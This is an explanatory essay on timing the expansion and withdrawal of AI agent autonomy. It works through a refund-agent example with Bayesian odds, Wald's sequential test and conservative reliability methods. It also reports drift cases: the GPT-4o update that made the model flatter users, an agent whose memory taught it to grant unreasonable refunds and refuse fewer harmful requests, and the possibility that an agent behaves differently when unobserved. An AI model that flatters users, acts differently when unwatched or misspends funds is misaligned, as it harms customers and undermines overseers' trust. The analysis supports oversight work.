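# How fast to expand or withdraw the autonomy of AI agents whose reliability changes

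## What is being decided: how much an AI agent may do without approval

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions in some environment. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and sends a refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts software as an agent if its language model controls the workflow, determining which step comes next, which tool to use (a tool is any outside function it can call, such as a payment system) and when the job is finished. Every organisation that runs an agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work.

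The usual advice is to check every action at first, watch how the agent does, and then let it handle some actions alone. The OpenAI guide recommends human oversight of sensitive actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This advice leaves open how much confidence is enough, how quickly a record with few errors can justify that confidence, and what to do if the agent has changed since it earned its permissions. Statisticians worked on versions of these questions long before language models existed, to decide when to stop a medical trial or raise an alarm on a production line.

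### Autonomy levels

An agent's autonomy level is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each first. Granting autonomy enlarges that set, and withdrawing autonomy shrinks it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting that does this in Claude Code, a programming agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder and run a few common file commands without asking. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the person's place. Users can switch modes during a session without changing the agent's abilities.

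An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, meaning what it can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can have a lot if its job is simple and narrow. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

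*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents at ExxonMobil that are allowed to operate one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and carry out a repair from a stated goal, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly judged bulk reload of missing data can corrupt downstream systems. The second helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent answer and a decision can't be reversed once the wrong equipment is down a well. The company can raise or lower either agent's permission without reassessing what the agent is able to do.

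*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether an action can be undone as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. Requiring sign-off for every refund, for example, does not make the money easier to get back.

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | Role of the user | Division of work | Example, as of June 2025 |
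|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent (despite its name) |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Devin, a programming agent |
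| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, an automated research system |

Products rarely sit at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products. It placed ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, and agents built with HubSpot's Breeze at level 5 once a company has switched on automatic triggers. The labels are also coarse. If an agent may pay refunds of up to $50 without approval and the company raises that limit to $200, the agent has gained autonomy, but the staff are still classed as approvers. A definition based on permitted actions therefore suits questions of timing better. The scheme also treats whoever makes the request as the "user", which in customer service means the customer. The relevant role here is that of the employee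 who approves the refund.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A third party, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then issue the certificate or send the case back. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (model, prompts, tools) and one operating environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

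Under the renewal rule, permission should lapse when the agent changes, but this depends on somebody noticing the change. An autonomy case shows that the agent stops to ask where it should, but not how often it errs when it goes ahead. A companion proposal, the assisted evaluation, comes closer to measuring that. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, they repeat the tasks with approvals only, then with advice as well, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed sets its level. This makes the level depend on capability again, since a better agent needs less help to pass, and the level describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test.

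### Reliability and drift

Reliability is the probability that the agent makes no serious error on a task of a stated kind. An agent that makes a serious error on 1 refund in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable on refunds, but that figure doesn't predict how reliably it would cancel subscriptions.

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not transfer directly to AI agents, for three reasons. Failure is ambiguous, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the tasks that an open-ended agent will meet. The operating conditions also keep changing, because the software, data and users around the agent change. The third objection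 still applies when an agent has one narrow job, but the first two are much weaker. For example, a company whose agent handles refunds can write down what a seriously wrong refund is, and it knows roughly what its customers ask for.

Rabanser and colleagues measure more than the error rate, including whether an agent gives the same answer to the same request, whether rewording the request worsens its performance, and whether its stated confidence matches its success. A single error rate leaves out this information, some of which is useful. If all the errors fall on one recognisable kind of claim, the company can send those claims to a person and leave the rest to the agent, which it cannot do if the same number of errors are scattered at random. Still, the error rate is the natural starting point for working out costs. Refunds are also a fair test case, because wrong charges and refunds were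 the most common violation across all the models in the team's simulated airline customer service runs.

Drift is any change over time in the probability of a serious error, sudden or gradual, whatever its cause. The supplier may update the model, or a database may start returning dates in a new format. The shop may begin to sell goods with unfamiliar warranty terms, or fraudsters may find wording that gets past the agent. In the last two cases, the agent's reliability changes even though its software does not.

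### The refund agent

Suppose a shop's refund agent does 1,000 tasks a week. Review by an employee costs $2 a task and catches every serious error. A serious error that nobody reviews costs $1,000. The agent makes a serious error on 1 task in 1,000 when it is in the good state and on 5 in 1,000 when it is in the bad state, and the shop does not know which state the agent is in. The expected cost per task is as follows.

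| | Reliable (good state) | Unreliable (bad state) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reviewing | $2 | $2 |
| Let it act | 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 | 0.005 × $1,000 = $5 |

Autonomy gains the shop $1 a task in the good state and loses it $3 a task in the bad state. At 1,000 tasks a week, granting autonomy too late costs the shop $1,000 for each week of delay, because it keeps paying to check an agent that no longer needs it. Withdrawing autonomy too late costs $3,000 a week, because the agent works unchecked after it has entered the bad state. The first error is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary wage bill. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) asks both timing questions about a coding agent that has just looked for a file in the wrong place: should the supervisor take over now, and when should the agent regain its autonomy?

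The break-even error rate comes from setting the two costs equal. Review costs $2, and letting the agent act costs $1,000 times the probability of a serious error, so the two match at 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The shop cannot observe that probability directly. What it can have is a degree of belief, q, that the agent is in the bad state. The expected gain per task from letting it act is

(1 − q) × $1 − q × $3 = $1 − $4q,

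which is zero at q = 25%. The error rates give the same answer, since 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% = 0.2%. So the shop should let the agent act only if it is more than 75% sure that the agent is good. The line moves a long way with the cost of an error. At $500 an error, the shop could put up with a 75% chance of the bad state. At $2,000, autonomy would gain it nothing even in the good state.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same all-or-nothing rule in general form. Every action should be reviewed if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise none should be. The rule changes if errors spread through other unreviewed actions, because harm per action then rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. In that model, an agent whose harm per action starts at a third of the review cost should act unreviewed about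 78% of the time. The refund example leaves out this spread of errors because one customer's refund seldom affects another's.

Later sections relax most of its other simplifications. The agent stays in one state, so its reliability does not drift. The shop learns of every error at once, although in practice an unreviewed error may surface only when somebody complains. Switching costs nothing, so the same 25% threshold applies to both granting and withdrawing autonomy. There is only one agent and more than enough reviewers, and the shop checks either all of the agent's work or none of it. The agent also behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.

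Perfect review is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were approving a coding agent's commands when a plainly dangerous one appeared. Only 13.6% blocked it. If the shop's reviewers did no better, $2 of review would prevent $0.68 of expected loss per task in the bad state. Skipping review would then be cheaper, but that is more a reason to improve the review, or to stop letting the agent handle refunds, than a reason to trust the agent. Smaller shortfalls matter too. In *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points.

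The flat $1,000 is also a simplification. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The $1,000 can represent the average loss, but an average that depends on rare, very large losses is hard to estimate from a short record (the sequence of an agent's past tasks with known outcomes).

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The shop needs a way to revise q as results come in. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of the bad state are its probability divided by the probability of the good state, so 50% is odds of 1 and the break-even 25% is odds of 1/3. For any piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

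P(bad | E) = P(bad) × P(E | bad) / P(E)

P(good | E) = P(good) × P(E | good) / P(E)

where P(E | bad) means the probability of seeing E if the agent is in the bad state. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

odds after = odds before × P(E | bad) / P(E | good).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is bad than if it is good. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability.

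A serious error by the refund agent has a likelihood ratio of 0.005/0.001 = 5, so it multiplies the odds of the bad state by five. A clean task has a ratio of 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996, so it lowers the odds by about 0.4%. If the shop puts the chance of the bad state at 10%, which is odds of 1/9, and lets the agent act, one serious error raises the odds to 5/9. That is a probability of 36%, well above the 25% line. It would then take about 400 clean tasks in a row to bring the odds back to 1/9.

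Over a whole record the ratios multiply. After k serious errors and n clean tasks,

odds after = odds before × 5^k × (0.995/0.999)^n.

This holds only if the agent stays in one state throughout and the outcomes of its tasks are independent within that state. If a single faulty price table produces thirty wrong refunds in an afternoon, multiplying by five for each refund counts one fault as thirty separate warnings.

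## How much clean work justifies autonomy if reliability is constant

Suppose first that the refund agent never changes and that its errors are independent. The shop reviews all of the agent's work while the record builds up. Even in this simple case, reasonable methods give answers from 274 to about 3,000 for how many clean tasks the shop should see before it ends the review. Most of the gap comes from how much the shop assumes about the agent beforehand and what it wants to be sure of.

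### The rule of three

One method assumes almost nothing and starts from the chance of a clean record. An agent that makes a serious error with probability p gets through n tasks without one with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a surprise. By convention, statisticians often treat anything less likely than 5% as too surprising to accept, so the highest error rate still compatible with n clean tasks solves

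(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have data on more than 30 patients. After 300 clean refunds, the shop can put an upper bound of 1% on the agent's error rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean refunds, or three weeks' work.

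The "95% confidence" in this bound means that if the agent's true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, the shop also needs a starting belief about the rate.

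Three thousand clean tasks is a poor standard for the refund agent. In its good state, the agent errs on exactly 1 task in 1,000 and has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without an error, so the shop would nearly always reject an agent this good. One error in the record raises the requirement to about 4,740 tasks.

The break-even error rate of 0.2% makes more sense as a target, and it takes about 1,500 clean tasks to show that the agent's rate is lower. In general, the number of clean tasks needed is three times the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review, here 3 × $1,000/$2. A good agent has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 clean tasks on the first attempt.

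Treating the upper bound as the error rate can also lead to too much review. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. After the refund agent completes 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, unreviewed refunds would cost an average of $3 each, so the shop would keep paying $2 for review. But if the shop initially considered the good and bad states equally likely, Bayes' rule now puts the chance of the bad state at 1.8%. Letting the agent act without review would then save an average of 93 cents a task, or about $930 a week.

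*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the objection that combining bounds also compounds their caution. Suppose the shop sorts its refunds into ten kinds and has 300 clean tasks of each. The bound for each kind is 1%, so the average of the bounds is also 1%, but pooling the same 3,000 tasks gives a bound of 0.1%.

### Very low error rates

The rule becomes impractical as errors get more expensive. If a serious error cost $10 million and review still cost $2, the break-even rate would be 1 in 5 million. Showing that the agent's error rate was below that would take 15 million clean tasks, or about 290 years at the shop's pace.

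Engineers met this problem in aircraft long before anyone met it in AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil transport aircraft. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. Their formula for the chance that it survives another t hours is

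t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand clean hours therefore justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours would require a billion clean hours first. A strong prior belief can make up for missing test hours, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

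One possible basis for such a belief is the developer's earlier successes. Under the same assumption of ignorance, if all n earlier products succeeded, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier with eight good agents, that probability is 90%, which would be plenty for a refund agent but far too low for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate generous, because a new product is seldom just like the old ones.

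*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. The calculation uses the formula behind the rule of three, with miles in place of tasks.

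Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, whatever the rate, because precision depends on the number of failures seen. At human drivers' death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. A refund agent in the good state would need 96,000 tasks, nearly two years' work, for the shop to estimate its 0.1% error rate that precisely. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million clean miles would be informative about them. An organisation that can count frequent, minor errors is in a better position than one that must wait for disasters, provided that the minor errors are related to the disasters.

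Safety engineers were still arguing about the report in December 2025. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which Koopman called it dated and spoke of threats to the validity of such calculations. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini defending its conclusion for the case where accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes. Both can be right, because the arithmetic is sound but hardly anyone has a clean record as their only evidence. People also don't have to settle a system's whole future at once. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, proposes asking for confidence only in the next stretch of operation and extending it as the record grows.

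### Wald's sequential test

In the running example, the shop also knows that the agent's error rate is one of two numbers, and it can check the record after every task instead of waiting for a set total. The statistician Abraham Wald built a test for this situation, the sequential probability ratio test, and described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It is a stopping rule, which is a rule fixed in advance for whether to decide now or keep watching, given the evidence so far. For the refund agent, it works as follows.

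1. Name the two error rates to be told apart: 0.1% and 0.5%.
2. Choose how often each wrong verdict is tolerable. Here the shop accepts a 5% chance of passing a bad agent and a 5% chance of failing a good one.
3. Start a score at zero. After a clean task, add ln(0.999/0.995) = 0.00401. After a serious error, add ln(0.001/0.005) = −1.609.
4. Pass the agent if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. Fail it if the score drops to −2.944. Otherwise, look at another task.

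The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, inverted so that evidence for the good state is positive. The threshold of 2.944 corresponds to a ratio of 19, so a good agent is at least 19 times as likely as a bad one to produce any record that reaches it. Bad agents therefore pass at most one nineteenth as often as good agents, which keeps the first kind of mistake at about 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower threshold.

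An agent that makes no serious errors passes after 734 tasks, and a good agent has a 48% chance of passing this way. One serious error cancels the evidence from about 401 clean tasks, and two in the first 70 tasks fail the agent.

The expected number of tasks is the average final score divided by the average change in score per task. For a good agent, the average change is 0.999 × 0.00401 − 0.001 × 1.609, or about 0.0024. Its score ends at 2.944 about 95% of the time and at −2.944 about 5% of the time, an average of 2.65, so the expected number is 2.65/0.0024, or about 1,100 tasks. For a bad agent, the average change is −0.0041, which gives about 650 tasks. These figures assume the score ends exactly on one of the lines, but a single error can carry it well past the lower line, so the true average number of tasks for bad agents is somewhat higher.

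A test with a fixed number of tasks would need about 1,830 tasks to achieve the same error probabilities, and would pass the agent if it made four or fewer serious errors. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* calls this kind of saving considerable. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with error probabilities at least as low, the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

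The sequential test requires 734 clean tasks, while the rule of three requires 3,000, because the sequential test only has to distinguish a serious-error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. An agent with the 0.5% rate would make about 3.7 serious errors in 734 tasks, so a clean run of that length is strong evidence against that rate. The rule of three has to exclude every rate above 0.1%, including 0.11%, which is almost identical in practice.

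The saving depends on the agent's true error rate being close to one of the two rates the test assumes. If an agent errs on 0.25% of its tasks, the shop loses money by letting it act, since the break-even rate is 0.2%. Yet the agent passes about half the time, because its score has no tendency to rise or fall. The loss would be only 50 cents a task, compared with $3 for an agent in the bad state. Using just two rates is more defensible because the test is least reliable where a wrong decision costs the least.

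### When to stop reviewing

The 5% error probabilities were a convention, and the shop has no particular reason to care about them. It cares about money, and it breaks even when q, the probability of the bad state, is 25%. From even odds, the number of clean tasks that brings q down to 25% solves

(0.995/0.999)^n = 1/3,

which gives 274. Waiting for the sequential test to finish would mean holding out until q is 5%.

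The shop needs no margin on the 25% threshold if it can take the permission back at no cost and learns of every error immediately. Under those conditions, it learns the same thing whether or not it reviews the next refund, so it can decide by comparing the costs for that refund alone.

This standard is lenient, since a third of bad agents, starting from even odds, would reach the 25% line at some point. The shop can tolerate this because the next serious error raises q to 62.5% and returns the agent to full review.

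Suppose instead that the grant of autonomy cannot be undone, because the shop is about to dismiss its reviewers for good. It expects to use the agent for another 52,000 tasks, a year's work. If the agent is bad, granting it autonomy costs 52,000 × $3 = $156,000, while another week of review costs at most $1,000 in lost savings.

Say q has just fallen to 24%. Granting autonomy now has a small expected gain of 52,000 × (0.76 × $1 − 0.24 × $3) = $2,080. Alternatively, the shop could review 1,000 more tasks and then let the agent act only if it has made no more than two serious errors. A good agent would pass this check 92% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time. The expected gain over the remaining 51,000 tasks is

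51,000 × (0.76 × 0.92 × $1 − 0.24 × 0.12 × $3),

or about $31,000. Waiting is worth about fifteen times as much as acting at once, even though acting at once is already profitable on average.

The best rule for a permanent grant checks after every task. Let the agent's remaining service last N tasks on average, with the same small chance of ending after each one. The shop should then grant autonomy when the odds of the bad state fall to k/(3 + 3k), where k is the positive solution of

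0.999 × (0.999/0.995)^k + 0.001 × 5^(−k) = 1 + 1/N.

At this point, granting autonomy now and waiting for one more task are worth the same. As N grows, k shrinks and the threshold becomes stricter. When the remaining service is very short, k is large and the odds approach the break-even value of 1/3.

| Type of grant | Grant when the chance of the bad state falls to | Clean tasks needed from even odds |
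|---|---|---|
| Reversible at no cost | 25% | 274 |
| Permanent, 1,000 tasks left on average | 8.1% | about 610 |
| Permanent, 13,000 tasks left | 1.0% | about 1,140 |
| Permanent, 52,000 tasks left | 0.26% | about 1,480 |

With the same agent, costs and starting belief, the required record is more than five times as long if the decision has to last a year. Most real grants lie between the first row and the last. A company can usually withdraw permission, but unreviewed errors may take weeks to be found, and reviewers who have moved to other jobs are slow to replace. Both delays make the grant harder to undo and move the best threshold away from break-even.

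The amount of clean work needed also depends on the starting belief. A shop that starts at 10%, perhaps because the supplier's previous eight agents were all good, is already below 25% and should let the agent act from the first task if the grant is reversible. Before making a permanent grant with a year's work ahead, it would still want more than 900 clean tasks.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

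So far the shop has assumed that an agent that is not good errs on exactly 0.5% of its tasks, which no real shop knows. A full Bayesian analysis would replace the two rates with a prior, a distribution of belief over every possible error rate, and somebody has to supply it. Strigini complains that engineers who pick a standard mathematical curve as the prior are in effect pretending to know more than they do.

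Zhao and colleagues found that a flat prior, which treats all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives almost exactly the same mileages as Kalra and Paddock's method. This prior is less neutral than it looks, because it implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that the agent gets more than half its refunds wrong, and nobody would put such an agent in front of customers.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the worst result after taking the test data into account, and reports that result. If it is acceptable, the assessor can go ahead without having to defend a full prior distribution.

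For clean records, the worst prior in Zhao and colleagues' analysis is simple. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a target ε, and let p be the less demanding bound that they want to demonstrate. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the least impressive rate that the belief allows. It puts the rest at p, the rate that fails the bound and is hardest to tell from success. Bayes' rule then gives the number of clean tasks needed for 95% confidence:

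n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the 275 million miles, with a target a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the target needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Assuming the worst case can thus require less evidence than the classical method, if the assessor starts with a well-founded belief. For cars, that belief might rest on a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. A similar safeguard for a language model agent could be ordinary code that refuses any refund above the price of the order.

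Suppose the shop is 50% sure that the refund agent's error rate is at most 0.1%, but assumes nothing about how high the rate is otherwise. It needs about 2,940 clean tasks to be 95% sure that the rate is below the break-even 0.2%. When the agent could have only one of two error rates, 734 were enough for 95% confidence that it was good. More are needed now because the worst case is an agent whose error rate is just above 0.2%. If the shop were 90% sure at the start that the rate was at most 0.1%, it would need about 750.

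However, an agent with an error rate just above 0.2% would cost the shop almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues stress that no single prior is the worst for every purpose, and that using one for the wrong purpose leads to unjustified optimism. The shop's costs depend on the expected error rate, for which they give a separate formula. By that formula, with the same 50% belief, 278 clean tasks bring the worst-case expected rate down to 0.2%. The most damaging alternative at that point is an agent that errs on about 0.56% of its tasks. That is enough to be expensive, but the agent could still have handled 278 refunds cleanly by luck. The bad state in the running example is close to this worst case, so the two-rate calculation gave almost the same number of tasks, 274.

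Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to forecasts and to records that contain failures. In one example, they calculate how many clean tasks would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. With a flat prior, the number is 4,602. It rises to 46,861 when they keep only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate and assume the worst case for the rest of the prior.

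The increase is tenfold because the stated beliefs were very weak. They gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. After one failure, the totals become 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor had stated beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure would reduce the conservative forecast to zero and no number of later successes could raise it, because those beliefs wouldn't rule out software that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad regard this as a fair reflection of how little the assessor has claimed. An organisation that expects a few errors, as any user of a language model should, therefore has to say more about its beliefs than "probably good" before the method is useful to it.

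### What if errors come in clusters?

All these calculations depend on three assumptions: the error rate is constant, the tasks in the record are representative of the tasks to come, and task outcomes are independent. The first assumption fails if the agent drifts. The second fails if the shop tests its agent on easy refunds, or if the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

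Task outcomes are not independent whenever one cause, such as a faulty price table, affects many tasks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, for a cautious assessor, the possibility of clustered errors matters even before any appear, and a spotless record is not always good news.

The extended model has a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Outcomes are independent if this probability equals the overall failure rate, and failures cluster if it is higher. In the extreme case, every outcome in the test matches the first, so the system either always succeeds or always fails. An assessor who cannot rule out some clustering has to give this extreme case a little weight.

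In the first example, an assessor is 75% sure that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to be confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that test outcomes are independent, every clean test raises that confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls for as long as the clean tests continue.

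To see why, suppose the shop is 50% sure that the refund agent's error rate is at most 0.1%, and gives a 1% chance to the extreme kind of clustering in an agent that fails the 0.2% standard. Salako and Zhao's worst-case prior then gives the following figures.

| Clean tasks | Conservative confidence that the error rate is below 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 69% |
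| 5,000 | 25% |

Up to about 2,000 tasks, a clean record is mainly evidence against an ordinary agent with an error rate of 0.2%. Beyond that, it also becomes hard to explain with an error rate of 0.1%. An agent with that rate would make about five serious errors in 5,000 tasks on average, and has less than a 1% chance of making none. The clustered agent has a 99.8% chance of a clean record of any length, because its first task almost certainly goes well and the rest turn out the same way. A longer clean record therefore makes the clustered agent a more likely explanation, and confidence never gets near 95%.

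The extreme case represents some ordinary problems. The test tasks may all be easy, or whoever checks the results may be missing failures. If reviewers approve everything, the record will be perfect even when the agent fails.

These figures are lower bounds on confidence, so a sensible person may be more confident than they suggest. The most likely explanation of 5,000 clean refunds may well be that the agent's failure rate is far below 0.1%. The worst-case method ignores this possibility because the shop never assigned it a probability. Salako and Zhao find that the decline in confidence disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, and confidence then rises towards a ceiling. A simple shutdown device in a nuclear plant could plausibly have no faults, but that assumption is hard to defend for a language model.

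A few observed failures also help. Two isolated errors among thousands of clean tasks show that the first outcome did not determine all the others, and that somebody is noticing errors when they occur. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although each failure adds a lot to the number of clean tasks needed. Consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

More clean tasks of the same kind cannot make a suspiciously perfect record more credible, so the shop needs a different kind of evidence. It could slip deliberately wrong refunds into the review queue. If the reviewers caught all of 50 planted errors, the rule of three would put their miss rate for similar errors below about 6%.

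## What changes when reliability drifts

So far we have assumed that the refund agent's error rate is constant. If it can change, old tasks gradually stop being evidence of how the agent performs today. A longer clean record then reduces doubt only up to a point, and some doubt always remains. Where that point lies depends on what makes agents change and how often they do.

### Updates to the model

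On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Offline tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. In the roughly one year since GPT-4o came out, OpenAI had released five major updates to it under the same name.

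Newer models are usually more capable, but not always more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The reliability gains were moderate in simulated customer service and close to zero on open-ended assistant tasks.

An update can also help one application and harm another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had different models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, using the same prompts for each model. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another that broke the judgement into a list of questions.

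Even if a new version of a model performs better on average, it may fail on tasks that the old one handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the pair of models, and the new versions got 17 to 40 of those wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a sign that would predict the flips, but none worked best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more on harder mathematics and code.

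### Prompts, tools and memory

An agent can change while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
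- On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

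The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who reviewed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first.

Agents that keep a memory of past tasks can change without anybody touching the software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. In a separate experiment, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests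 before it built up a memory and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat its memories as references raised the figure to 66.9%.

Small changes to tools may matter less than one would expect. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and altered data formats, most models handled the changes well. The models differed much more in how they handled reworded instructions.

### The mix of tasks

An agent's error rate is an average over the tasks it receives, so it changes when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.05% of ordinary returns and 1.05% of warranty claims. If 5% of its tasks are warranty claims, its overall error rate is 0.1%, the good state. At 15% the rate reaches the break-even 0.2%, and at 45% it is 0.5%, the bad state.

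OpenAI noticed a shift of this kind while investigating the GPT-4o update. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and flattery does more harm there than in most other uses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that longer prompts can steadily degrade a model's output. A shop's agent could therefore make more errors on the same kinds of refund if customers start sending long complaint histories.

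This is the easiest kind of drift to handle if the shop records each task's type. The shop can then see the share of warranty claims rise within days, long before enough errors have built up to show in the total.

### Faults in serving the model

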